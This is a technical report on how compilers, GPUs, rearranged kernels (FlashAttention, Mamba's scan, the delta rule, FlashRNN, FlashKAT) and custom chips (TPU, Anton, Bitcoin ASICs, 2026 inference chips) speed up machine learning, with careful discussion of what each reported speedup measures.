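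The gain also depends on the number format. When PyTorch's developers released the compiler in 2023, they reported that training became 21 per cent faster on average with 32-bit numbers and 51 per cent faster with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The chip finishes multiplications sooner in 16-bit arithmetic, so the steps that the compiler can merge take up a larger share of the time.

These gains are averages over published models that many people had already used. A new method with an unusual structure may gain more, because it may have many more small operations in a row for the compiler to merge. But a method that keeps returning to Python to decide what to do next gives the compiler only short stretches of code to work on, and may gain nothing.

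### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

An ordinary processor core is built to finish one sequence of instructions as soon as possible. Much of its area holds circuits that predict the next instruction and caches that reduce the time spent waiting for memory. A graphics processor has to run the same short program to compute the colours of millions of pixels, and the order in which the pixels are finished does not matter. Designers therefore use the area for large numbers of simple arithmetic units, with groups of units executing the same instruction on different numbers. While one group waits for memory, the chip switches to another whose data has arrived.

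Neural networks fit this design unusually well. In a typical layer, each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights (the network's parameters), and the chip can compute thousands of outputs at once because none depends on another. Hardly any of the work involves choosing between two courses of action, which would leave part of a group idle while the rest proceeds. Training also processes many examples together, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them, which raises the number of operations per byte.

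In the early years, the main obstacle was the connection between the graphics card and the rest of the computer, which was much slower than the card's own memory. A program that sent data across it for every operation could lose all the speed it had gained from using the card. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, kept the network's weights on the card permanently and sent training examples over in large batches. They were training deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time.

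Their graphics card program ran up to 70 times faster than a version for a dual-core processor, with the largest gain on the largest networks, which give the card the most parallel work. For a network with 100 million weights, they reported that training time fell from several weeks to about a day, which suggests a factor nearer 20 or 30. They also reported gains of 5 to 15 times for a second method, sparse coding, but they used a new algorithm designed to suit the card, so those gains reflect both a better algorithm and better use of the hardware.

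Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*, wrote a graphics-processor version of backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, which was then more than 20 years old. It ran about 40 times faster on an NVIDIA GTX 280 than on the machine's main processor, an Intel Core 2 Quad. Their largest network, with 12 million weights, took 114 hours to train, which would have been about 190 days on the main processor. The network misread 0.35 per cent of the digits in a standard test, a record at the time. The algorithm contained no new ideas, but it beat more elaborate methods because the faster processor made it practical to use a bigger network and train it far more.

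### How much of the gain belongs to the graphics processor

By 2010 programmers in many fields were reporting that graphics processors had made their code at least 100 times faster. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tested this on 14 kernels, including matrix multiplication, sorting, image filtering and collision detection. They tuned each kernel for both an Intel Core i7 and a GTX 280 graphics card. On the Intel chip that meant using all four cores, the vector instructions and the cache, much as in Leiserson's ladder. After this tuning, the graphics card was only 2.5 times faster on average and about 14 times faster in the best case.

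Lee and colleagues all worked for Intel, and NVIDIA soon replied that the graphics card they tested was from its previous generation and that a 14-fold advantage was respectable. Its better argument was that most programmers never tune their code for an ordinary processor to this standard. But the chips' specifications support Lee and colleagues' main point. The GTX 280 had a peak of 933 billion operations per second, and the Core 2 Quad in Cireşan's machine had about 85 billion, so perfect code on both would have made the card about 11 times faster. The remaining factor of almost 4 in the reported 40-fold speedup must have come from processor code that used its chip less fully than the new code used the card. Running the old program on only one of the four cores, for example, would have had this effect.

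This distinction matters a great deal for predictions, though it hardly matters to a researcher who just wants an answer sooner, since the job still took a fortieth of the time. Multiplying a factor of 24 for tuning ordinary code by a factor of 40 for moving to a graphics processor gives nearly 1,000. That product is too high because part of the 40 comes from the untuned code leaving hardware idle, which the 24 already counts. Replacing the 40 with the average of 2.5 from Lee and colleagues gives 60.

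The ratio of 2.5 is out of date for neural networks. NVIDIA has since added units that only multiply small matrices, and its chips' advantage over ordinary processors is now far larger for that operation. The old ratio is still a useful warning for work with many branches and scattered memory accesses. A new algorithm made of neural networks will almost certainly run on graphics processors from the start, so its first version will already include this gain.

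### Moving the simulator as well

Reinforcement learning was an exception for years. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated environment such as a game or a model of a robot. The program's neural network ran on a graphics processor, while the simulator ran on ordinary processor cores. At every step, the simulator sent its result to the graphics processor and waited for the network to choose an action. The networks were often small, so the graphics processor spent most of its time waiting for the simulator.

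*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) runs both simulation and training on one NVIDIA graphics processor. It simulates thousands of copies of a robot at once, computes their rewards, and passes the results to the network without moving data out of the graphics processor's memory. The paper reports that training on complex robotics tasks was 100 to 1,000 times faster than with a conventional setup, which runs the simulator on a central processor and the network on a graphics processor.

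Other groups did the same for games by rewriting them in JAX, a Python library that compiles array calculations for graphics processors and similar chips. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote Crafter, a simple survival game that researchers use to test exploration and planning. The new version ran up to 250 times faster than the Python original. A program could play a billion steps and learn from them in under an hour on one chip, a rate of at least 278,000 steps per second.

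Very large speedups in this literature usually count many runs at once. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, moved a set of environments for several cooperating or competing programs onto a graphics processor. A single training run became about 14 times faster than with existing software. When they trained many networks side by side, the speedup rose to 12,500 times, because one small network leaves most of a large chip idle. Researchers get the larger gain when they compare hundreds of settings or random seeds, but not when they are waiting for one network to learn.

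*NAVIX* (2024), by Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues, shows a similar spread. They rewrote MiniGrid, a collection of small maze-like puzzles, and reported speedups of more than 200,000 times when the chip runs a large batch of environments. They also reported that week-long experiments finished in 15 minutes, a speedup of about 670 times. Once simulation takes almost no time, most of what remains is the time spent training the network, which a faster simulator can't reduce.

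Some of these gains would also have been possible on ordinary processors, as Lee and colleagues found for other programs. Crafter and MiniGrid were written in Python, so their rewrites removed the interpreter's overhead as well as moving them to a different chip. In *PufferLib 2.0*, Joseph Suarez (2025) instead wrote simple games in C, kept them on the main processor and passed data efficiently to the graphics processor. Training ran at about a million steps per second. The games differ too much from Craftax for a fair speed comparison, but a tuned simulator on the main processor is evidently fast enough to keep a small network busy.

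Steps per second also overstate the gain if the learning program has to change to use them. With thousands of copies running together, the network typically updates after a short stretch from each, instead of a long stretch from a few. It may then need more steps in total to learn the same behaviour. If the simulator is 100 times faster but the learner needs three times as many steps, the gain is about 33 times. Strictly speaking, the algorithm is also no longer quite the same. Training time to a fixed level of skill is a safer measure, and the drop from a week to 15 minutes is closer to that measure than the 200,000 figure is.

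Only some environments can move to a graphics processor, because the programmer has to express the whole simulation as the same operations applied across large arrays. This suits physics and simple games. An agent that learns by using a web browser, running other people's software or moving a real robot is still limited by their speed, however fast its own code becomes.

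## Gains from rearranging a learning algorithm to suit the chip

A new neural network design can run slowly even on a graphics processor with fast libraries, because the order of its steps, as first written, may leave the chip idle until data arrives from memory or the previous step finishes. Engineers can often reorder the steps without changing the result. These cases are the closest available evidence of how much faster a newly working learning algorithm could be made.

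### How FlashAttention works

Attention is the step in which a language model weighs how relevant other tokens are to the one it is processing. For each token, the network computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that pair of tokens. To turn each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, a function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

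A text of *N* tokens produces a table of *N* × *N* scores. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, *N* is 1,024 and each query has 64 numbers, so the table is 16 times as large as all the queries together. Standard code uses three kernels. The first computes the scores and writes them to main memory, the second reads them back and writes the weights, and the third reads the weights and averages the values, so the table moves between the chip and its memory four times.

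A graphics processor also has a small memory on the chip. On an A100, this memory delivers about 19 trillion bytes per second, roughly ten times as many as main memory, but holds only about 20 million bytes. GPT-2 medium computes attention in 16 parallel copies, called heads, so for a batch of 64 texts the tables in one layer take up about 2 billion bytes.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes attention without writing the table of scores to main memory. Its kernel cuts the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit on the chip. For each pair of tiles, it computes the scores, adds their contribution to the output, and discards them.

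The difficulty is that softmax divides by the total of a whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until it has seen every tile. It also needs the row's largest score, because programs subtract that from every score to stop the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. The kernel therefore keeps a running version of each: the largest score so far (*m*), the total so far (*t*) and the unfinished output so far (*o*). When a tile arrives with scores *s* and values *v*, and the largest score becomes *m*′, the kernel updates the other two:

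new *t* = *t* × e^(*m* − *m*′) + sum of e^(*s* − *m*′)

new *o* = *o* × e^(*m* − *m*′) + sum of e^(*s* − *m*′) × *v*

After the last tile, *o* divided by *t* is the exact answer. Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1, 4 and 3, in two tiles of two. After the first tile, the largest score is 2 and the total is e⁰ + e⁻¹, or 1.368. The second tile raises the largest score to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old total by e⁻², which gives 0.185, and adds e⁰ + e⁻¹ for the new scores. The result is 1.553, the same total as processing all four scores at once.

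Training needs the weights a second time, in the backward pass, when the program works out how each parameter should change. Standard code saves the whole table for this. FlashAttention saves only the largest score and the total for each row, two numbers instead of 1,024, and recomputes the weights tile by tile.

Because of this recomputation, FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the code it replaces. In a test on GPT-2 medium, the number of operations rose by 13 per cent, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but the data moved to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 billion bytes. Despite the extra arithmetic, the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, which is 5.7 times faster. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the usual gain over standard PyTorch code lower, at 2 to 3 times.

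### What faster attention did for whole models

Attention is only part of a language model, so by Amdahl's law the whole model speeds up less than attention does. Using FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 in 2.7 days on eight A100s. The same job took 3.5 times as long (9.5 days) with the popular Hugging Face library and 1.7 times as long (4.7 days) with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's tuned training software. All three models reached a perplexity of 18.2, meaning they predicted text equally well. Dao and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, on texts of only 512 tokens. This took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with the code NVIDIA had used to set a speed record.

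The saving also allowed training on longer texts. GPT-2 with a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days, faster than Megatron-LM could train it with 1,024, and its perplexity fell to 17.5. Transformers (the attention-based networks behind most language models) also improved on Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image of about 16,000 pixels, one pixel at a time, and decides whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or guessed at random. With FlashAttention, which changed the code but not the method, a transformer got 61.4 per cent right, where guessing gives 50.

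Dao and colleagues published in 2022, five years after the transformer. The running softmax had been in print since 2018. Companies were by then spending large sums on training transformers, yet nobody had previously released a kernel that put these pieces together for training. That counts against the assumption that heavy spending on an algorithm quickly uses up the easy gains. The delay may be partly due to models reading shorter texts in those years. The table grows with the square of the text's length, and the result for BERT suggests there was little to save at 512 tokens.

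### Four years of successors

FlashAttention still used only 25 to 40 per cent of the A100's arithmetic peak, while large matrix multiplications reach 80 to 90 per cent. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) about doubled its speed on the same chip. The first version gave each head of each text to one of the chip's 108 processing blocks, so a batch of a few long texts left many blocks idle. The second version also divides each text among the blocks. It does less arithmetic outside matrix multiplication as well, because an A100 does that arithmetic 16 times more slowly. For example, it divides by the running total once at the end, whereas the first version rescaled the output after every tile.

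Doubling the speed of attention made whole training runs only 4 to 29 per cent faster, with the larger gains on texts of 8,000 tokens. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained 1.4 times faster on texts of 2,000 tokens, and 3.1 times faster on texts of 8,000, than it did with code that used no version of FlashAttention.

The same program used much less of the capacity of NVIDIA's next chip, the H100, reaching only 35 per cent of its peak speed. Matrix multiplication had become so fast that the exponentials in softmax now took half as long as all the matrix multiplications, and the program did one after the other. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) computes the exponentials for one tile while multiplying matrices for another, which made the forward pass of attention 1.5 to 2 times faster. Dao had predicted the same gain a year earlier from the chip's specifications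 and the instructions the program wasn't using. A variant that uses 8-bit numbers is faster still but changes the answers slightly.

FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, the next generation of chip. The B200 roughly doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the exponential unit as it was, so matrix multiplication and the exponentials now take equally long. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) computes 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units instead, using a polynomial approximation. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times the hardware unit's, but rounding to 16 bits introduces an error about 40 times larger than the polynomial's, so the difference almost never shows. FlashAttention-4 also skips the rescaling step unless the largest score has risen enough to matter, and the final division corrects for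 the skipped rescaling.

| Version | Chip | Compared with | Gain in attention | Share of the chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, 2022 | A100 | Tuned code of the time | 2–4 times | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2, 2023 | A100 | FlashAttention | About 2 times | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3, 2024 | H100 | FlashAttention-2 | 1.5–2 times | Up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4, 2026 | B200 | NVIDIA's own library | 1.1–1.3 times | Up to 71% |

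Multiplying the gains in this table would give a misleading total, because versions 3 and 4 mostly recovered efficiency that the previous program had lost on a new chip. On a single chip, the A100, FlashAttention-2 was 3 to 10 times as fast as standard PyTorch code.

There seems to be little speed left to gain on the B200. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3 per cent, and its version was 1.5 per cent slower in one of the four settings tested. NVIDIA's library had been close behind FlashAttention-4, and NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques and caught up.

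Such kernels have become easier to write. In 2022 Dao and colleagues warned that each new variant of attention needed its own low-level program and a lot of engineering. Zadouri and colleagues wrote theirs in a language embedded in Python, which cut the time to compile a kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5. They report that people with a few months' experience of programming graphics processors can now extend their code. *AVO* (2026) already uses it as the reference point for an automated search for better kernels.

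### Networks that read in order

Attention compares all pairs of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Many rival designs process the text in order and update a fixed-size memory at each token. Their computation grows only in proportion to the length, but each update requires the result of the previous one, and graphics processors run such sequential work inefficiently. The update formula determines whether engineers can remove this dependence without changing the results.

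In state-space models, the formula is simple. The memory *h* after each token is

new *h* = *a* × old *h* + *b*

Two consecutive updates combine into one of the same form, with *a*₂ × *a*₁ in place of *a* and *a*₂ × *b*₁ + *b*₂ in place of *b*. The chip can therefore use a parallel scan, which combines all neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 tokens in a few tens of rounds at most.

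Early state-space models used the same *a* for every token, which allowed an even faster shortcut. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) let *a* and *b* depend on the token, so that the model could remember some tokens and ignore others. This change raised accuracy from 18.3 to 97.0 per cent on a test of copying certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones, but it also ruled out the shortcut. A standard scan would have been slow because it stores the memory's contents at every token, and the memory holds *n* numbers, typically 10 to 100, for each number in the input.

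Mamba's kernel does the whole scan on the chip, writes only the outputs to main memory, and recomputes the rest during training, as FlashAttention does. The standard version writes two sets of coefficients and one set of memory contents, each *n* times the size of the input, and reads them all back. If *n* is 16, it moves roughly 96 times the size of the input, while Mamba's kernel moves about three times. If memory bandwidth is the only limit, the kernel would therefore be some 30 times faster, with identical results. *RankMamba* (2024) repeats a better-known figure from Gu and Dao, that Mamba processes long texts 5 times faster than transformers of similar size. That figure compares two different algorithms, so it doesn't measure the speedup from the kernel.

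Gu and Dao published the algorithm and its fast version together, so there was no delay between the two. The delay had come earlier, as they write that previous state-space models avoided token-dependent updates because of the amount of computation required.

The delta rule needs a cleverer rearrangement. Here the memory is a matrix *M* that should return a value *v* when the network multiplies it by the matching key *k*. At each token, the network looks up what *M* currently returns for *k*, and writes a correction *u* that moves the answer towards *v*:

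*u* = β × (*v* − *M* × *k*)

new *M* = *M* + *u* × *k*ᵀ

The number β sets the strength of the correction, and *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. Every correction depends on all the earlier ones through *M*. But within a stretch of, for example, 64 tokens, *M* is the matrix from the start of the stretch plus the corrections made since. Substituting that into the first formula gives 64 equations in which each correction depends on earlier corrections only through products of keys. The chip can compute all those products in one matrix multiplication, solve the equations, and update *M* once for the whole stretch. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes 64 steps in sequence instead of 4,096.

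Researchers first proposed this kind of network, called DeltaNet, in 2021. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang et al., 2024) made its training parallel along the length of the text, with the same results as the step-by-step version apart from rounding. The paper reports a significant speedup over the existing code but doesn't give a single factor. The faster code made it possible to train DeltaNet as a language model of moderate size for the first time, and it did well against other designs with fixed-size memories. Until then, slow code had kept anyone from finding that out.

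### When the results have to change

A test-time training layer extends the same idea by using a small neural network as its memory and training that network on the incoming text. If the network has more than one layer, the update is no longer a simple sum of corrections, so the substitution that works for the delta rule fails.

The usual compromise is to update the memory once per chunk of tokens. Small chunks keep the memory up to date but use the chip poorly. Multiplying a matrix of 16-bit numbers by *C* tokens takes at most *C* operations for each byte of the matrix the chip fetches. With chunks of 16 tokens, a layer that fetches its memory for each chunk would reach at most 8 per cent of the peak on a Rubin chip, whose ridge point is 208 operations per byte. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the chunk size to between 2,048 and a million tokens, well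 above the ridge point. This needed no special kernels, since ordinary PyTorch code handles such large multiplications well. The paper, which appeared within about a year of the first work on these layers, reports better models in less training time.

Zhang and colleagues changed the algorithm, though. Their version uses the same memory for every token in a chunk, which treats the chunk as an unordered set, so they added short-range attention to handle the order within it. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses test-time training to give a decision-making program a long-term memory, attributes far greater utilisation on video to the large chunks. It could not use them itself because its tasks depend on the order of events within a chunk. The gain therefore comes from a change to the algorithm that happens to suit the hardware, and it is available only for some tasks.

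Later designs in the same family start from a better position. *ParaTTT* (2026) builds a layer with a deep memory out of existing kernels for the delta rule and a related method, so it benefits from years of tuning. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) uses plain PyTorch with no custom kernels, and reports enough detail to estimate how much of the chip's capacity goes unused. Training a model with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens took 132 hours of H100 time, and one with 1.3 billion parameters took 348. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 and 10 per cent of the chip's peak. The true figures are somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the memory's own updates. If good engineering could bring such a model to 40 per cent, it would train 4 to 6 times faster, which is a modest gain for a new design written without custom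 kernels.

Ordinary recurrent networks are the hardest to rearrange. The best known, the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997, multiplies its memory by a matrix at every token and passes the result through a curved function. Because of the curve, two steps can't be combined into one, so the steps have to run in order. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) still made each step faster. Plain code starts new kernels for every token and fetches the same matrix from main memory each time. For a memory of 768 numbers, the matrix takes up less than 5 million bytes, so its fused kernel loads the matrix into the chip's fastest storage once and keeps it there for the whole text.

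FlashRNN reports speedups of up to 50 times over plain PyTorch code. But PyTorch also includes NVIDIA's own LSTM kernel, which was about 3 times faster than FlashRNN's at the same memory size, so someone training an ordinary LSTM would gain nothing. The factor of 50 applies to new variants that NVIDIA's kernel doesn't cover, such as the sLSTM, which appeared seven months before FlashRNN.

Splitting the LSTM's memory into 12 separate parts cut training time further, from 9.9 hours to 5.9, and barely changed perplexity (22.1 and 22.2). The split network is a different one with fewer parameters, so this speedup doesn't count as better code. Training with NVIDIA's kernel, which should compute the same thing as the unsplit version, produced a clearly worse model, with a perplexity of 25.8. In a single run, the kernels' results differed by no more than rounding would explain, and Pöppel and colleagues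 left the gap in perplexity unresolved. Comparing kernel outputs is therefore not enough to show that a speedup leaves the results unchanged, and the trained models need to be compared too.

### A hundredfold gap in the backward pass

The largest gain in this group was in training a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. An ordinary network applies a fixed curve to each number between its matrix multiplications, whereas a Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns the shape of the curves. In 2024 two researchers built KAT, a transformer with learned curves. The curves needed so little computation that KAT nearly matched an ordinary transformer's speed in the forward pass, but training it was still extremely slow.

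*FlashKAT* (2025) traced the problem to the backward pass, where the chip spent most of its time waiting for memory. Many numbers share each curve, so the program has to add up many small contributions to the same few parameters. A reorganised kernel made training 86.5 times faster and reduced rounding errors. The fast version arrived less than a year after KAT. It is still about 25 per cent slower than an ordinary transformer, so the original was more than 100 times slower.

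| Method | Gain | Baseline | Same results? | Delay after first paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (FlashAttention) | 2–4 times | Tuned attention code | Yes | 5 years |
| Mamba's scan | About 30 times, estimated from memory traffic | Standard scan | Yes | None |
| Delta rule | Significant, no single figure | Earlier DeltaNet code | Yes | 3 years |
| Test-time training, large chunks | Far higher utilisation | Small chunks | No | About a year |
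| Recurrent networks (FlashRNN) | Up to 50 times | Plain PyTorch | Yes, unless the memory is split | 7 months for sLSTM |
| KAT (FlashKAT) | 86.5 times | KAT's original code | Yes | Under a year |

The gains of 50 and 86.5 times were for methods that few people used, so their baselines were poor. Attention, which the whole field depended on, gained 2 to 4 times from its first rearrangement. None of the methods with large gains beat the best existing systems. FlashKAT was still slightly slower than an ordinary transformer, and the fastest of FlashRNN's LSTMs took twice as long to train as a transformer of similar size and predicted text less well. In both cases the engineering removed an inefficiency that the transformer no longer had.

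### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure. Hooker expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas increasingly expensive to pursue, and the figures for attention support this. In the time an H100 takes to compute one exponential, its matrix units can do 256 operations. On a B200 they can do 512. A method that relies on anything except matrix multiplication falls further behind with each such generation, unless someone rearranges it.

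Recurrent networks may have lost favour partly because they suit the chip poorly. The benchmark study *TBD* (2018) found that translation programs built on LSTMs could not keep a graphics processor busy, even with large batches, while a transformer for the same task could. Researchers were then moving from LSTMs to transformers. Speed was not the only reason, since in Pöppel and colleagues' tests the transformer also learned more from the same amount of text. But LSTMs can do things that transformers can't. When tested on whether sequences longer than any in training contained an odd or even number of ones, LSTMs were always right, while the transformer and Mamba did little better than guessing.

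A typical new algorithm will probably gain less than the ones in the table above. The table includes only methods that somebody thought worth rearranging and found a way to rearrange. When no rearrangement exists, nobody publishes a speedup, and the method usually disappears.

The same selection also leaves out cases that point the other way. If researchers drop a good idea because its first version runs 100 times too slowly, its implementation overhang is large and nobody has measured it. The idea may come back years later, when someone finds a better arrangement or a new chip happens to suit it, as backpropagation did when Cireşan and colleagues moved it to a graphics card. The improvement would look sudden to people who had dismissed the idea.

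Comparing the number of operations with the running time should reveal in advance when a large speedup of this kind is possible. KAT needed about as much arithmetic as an ordinary transformer but took over 100 times as long to train, which suggested that the problem was in the code and not the method. Even so, the cause was easy to miss. According to FlashKAT, the researchers who built KAT had overlooked the memory stalls, as had others working on similar learned curves since 2019.

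## Gains from building chips for one algorithm

Besides rearranging code to suit an existing chip, engineers can design a chip to suit the algorithm. An ordinary processor can run any program, but it spends most of its energy fetching and decoding instructions, copying numbers into temporary storage and copying results back, rather than doing the calculation itself. A custom chip runs only one algorithm, so its designer can leave out most of these steps.

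### Closing a 500-fold gap

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, measured where the savings come from. They studied the compression of high-definition video in the H.264 format, a task for which companies already sold custom chips. Their initial design, with four simple general-purpose processors, used 500 times as much energy per frame as a custom chip and would have needed 500 times the area to match the custom chip's speed. They then customised the processors step by step.

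| Design | Energy per frame, compared with the custom chip |
|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | 500 times |
| With vector and combined instructions | 50 times |
| With special units for each part of the algorithm | 3 times |

Compressing one frame took about 8.6 billion instructions at 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. Most of the arithmetic was on whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits, and one such operation needs less than a picojoule, so over 99 per cent of the energy went to things other than this arithmetic. Eliminating the energy used to fetch and decode instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even removing everything except the arithmetic units would have cut energy use only 20-fold, because general-purpose units use far more energy than such small numbers require.

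Vector instructions, which each operated on 8 to 18 numbers, gave most of the first tenfold saving. Hameed and colleagues also let each processor start two or three operations at a time and merged common sequences of operations into single instructions. Modern processors already have similar features, so a well-tuned program on an ordinary chip starts from about the second row of the table.

To go further, Hameed and colleagues had to build hardware around the algorithm. Much of the work in video compression is finding where a block of pixels was in the previous frame. The program tries many positions and adds up the differences between pixels at each one. They built a unit that computes 256 differences at once. Its storage can shift the whole comparison image by a pixel in any direction, so the next position reuses nearly all the data. One instruction replaced hundreds, and this step became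 200 to 300 times faster and more efficient than at the start.

The last stage of compression gained much less, because it turns the results into a stream of bits one after another. It became 17 times faster and used an eighth as much energy. It had originally taken under 2 per cent of the total energy, but it dominated the total once the rest improved, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Intel's heavily tuned video software, running on a Pentium 4, also used about 500 times as much energy per frame as the custom chip, after adjustment for picture size and transistor generation, so a poor baseline does not explain the gap. The gap depends more on the task. An operation on decimal numbers takes about ten times as much energy as one on small whole numbers, so the overhead is a smaller share of the total. Hameed and colleagues calculated that a processor that does ten decimal operations at once is already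 close to the best possible efficiency. Programs that spend most of their energy moving data to and from memory also gain little from custom arithmetic.

Neural networks normally use decimal numbers and move a lot of data, so by this reasoning they should gain far less from specialized chips than video did. Designers of AI chips have addressed both problems by using fewer bits for each number and putting more memory next to the arithmetic circuits.

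### Google's first AI chip

In 2013 Google projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It rushed to build a chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), aiming for ten times as much work per dollar as graphics processors. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

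The centre of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The network's weights stay in the cells while the data pass from each cell to its neighbour, so the chip reads each piece of data once and uses it 256 times. A single instruction can keep the grid running for thousands of cycles, and the control circuits take up only 2 per cent of the chip.

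Jouppi and colleagues tested six programs that represented 95 per cent of the inference work in Google's data centres. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the NVIDIA K80 graphics processor and the Intel server processor that Google used at the time, and its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times higher. The TPU's transistors were no smaller than those of either of the other chips, so better manufacturing does not explain these gains.

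The TPU's advantage came partly from using short numbers. An 8-bit multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and the TPU ran at a quarter of its speed when both numbers had 16 bits. The K80 was also poorly suited to this job. Google's users were waiting for answers, so there was no time to collect large batches of requests, and with small batches the K80 was only slightly faster than the Intel processor. Current graphics processors have matrix units and short number formats, so anyone who rents one already gets much of what set the first TPU apart.

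The TPU left most of its capacity unused on many programs. A program had to do about 1,350 multiplications per byte of weights to reach the chip's peak speed. Four of the six programs did only 64 to 200, which limited them to 5 to 15 per cent of the peak. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that with the K80's faster memory, the TPU would have been 30 to 50 times faster than its rivals. They left out support for sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, to get the chip into service sooner.

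### Molecules and bitcoins

D. E. Shaw Research built a custom machine, Anton, to simulate how the atoms in a protein move. The simulation computes the forces among all the atoms, moves each atom slightly, and repeats this billions of times. The steps have to run in order, so adding more computers soon stops helping. Anton has 512 chips with fixed circuits that compute the forces between pairs of atoms, and a fast network for exchanging the results.

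The first full machine started work in 2008. It could simulate about 17 microseconds of motion per day for a protein in water, a system of some 23,600 atoms. Tuned code on large general-purpose parallel computers managed at most a few hundred nanoseconds per day at the time, so the gain was roughly 50 times or more. Some of it came from new ways of dividing up the calculation rather than from the chip.

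Bitcoin mining shows how far specialisation can go when a task suits it perfectly. Miners look for an input that a fixed scrambling function, SHA-256, turns into a number below some threshold. The only practical method is to try enormous numbers of inputs. Each attempt uses simple whole-number operations and hardly any memory, and doesn't depend on other attempts. Miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics processors, then to programmable chips (FPGAs) and finally to custom chips. *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) reports that the best custom chips made about 600,000 times as many attempts per second as an ordinary AMD processor, for the same chip area.

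### How much of the gain comes from better transistors

That figure of 600,000 includes many years of progress in manufacturing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff separated the two sources of improvement with a simple ratio:

specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from better transistors alone

"The Accelerator Wall" used data sheets for about 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to estimate the gain expected from better transistors, based on the number, size and speed of a chip's transistors and the power the chip could use. Across successive generations of custom Bitcoin chips, speed per unit of area rose by a factor of 510. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of only 1.7 for better design.

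The initial move from an ordinary processor to a custom chip gave a gain of a little over 1,000 times (600,000 divided by 510). Early custom mining chips used old manufacturing methods, so most of that gain must have come from specialisation. There was little left to improve afterwards, which SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, attributes to the chips simply repeating one fixed function in parallel. The main later improvement to the method gained about 20 per cent.

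The same pattern holds in other mature fields. Custom chips for decoding video became up to 64 times faster over about a decade, but the fastest made slightly worse use of their transistors than the oldest. Frame rates in computer games rose 13 to 16 times over several generations of graphics processors, with a specialisation return of 1 to 1.6. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found larger returns, of up to 6 times, for image-recognition networks on programmable chips. Researchers were still finding better ways to run those networks, and the pair expected the gains to level off as the field matured.

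A forecast should therefore count the gain from a custom chip once. That gain also depends on how specialised the chip it replaces is. If a custom chip gains a factor of 1,000 over an ordinary processor, we still know little about its gain over a graphics processor that already has hardware for multiplying matrices.

### Chips for language models in 2026

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is built only for inference with large language models. It has 64 processing sections, each with its own share of the main memory, so most data travel a short distance. Its peak of 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second is slightly below the 15 quadrillion of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra. OpenAI nevertheless reports better performance per watt than NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, and faster inference when users need quick answers (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). SemiAnalysis ran its own benchmarks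 on the chip in OpenAI's laboratories and judged it industry-leading, which is unusual for a first attempt.

Jalapeño still runs software and can switch between models. Google is reportedly developing a more specialised chip, informally named Frozen v2, which would fix part of the structure of its Gemini model in the circuits. Google's engineers project that it will produce 6 to 10 times more tokens per watt than the company's latest TPUs, according to James (2026), *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip*. This is a forecast for an unfinished chip, but TPUs are a good baseline because they are already specialised for neural networks.

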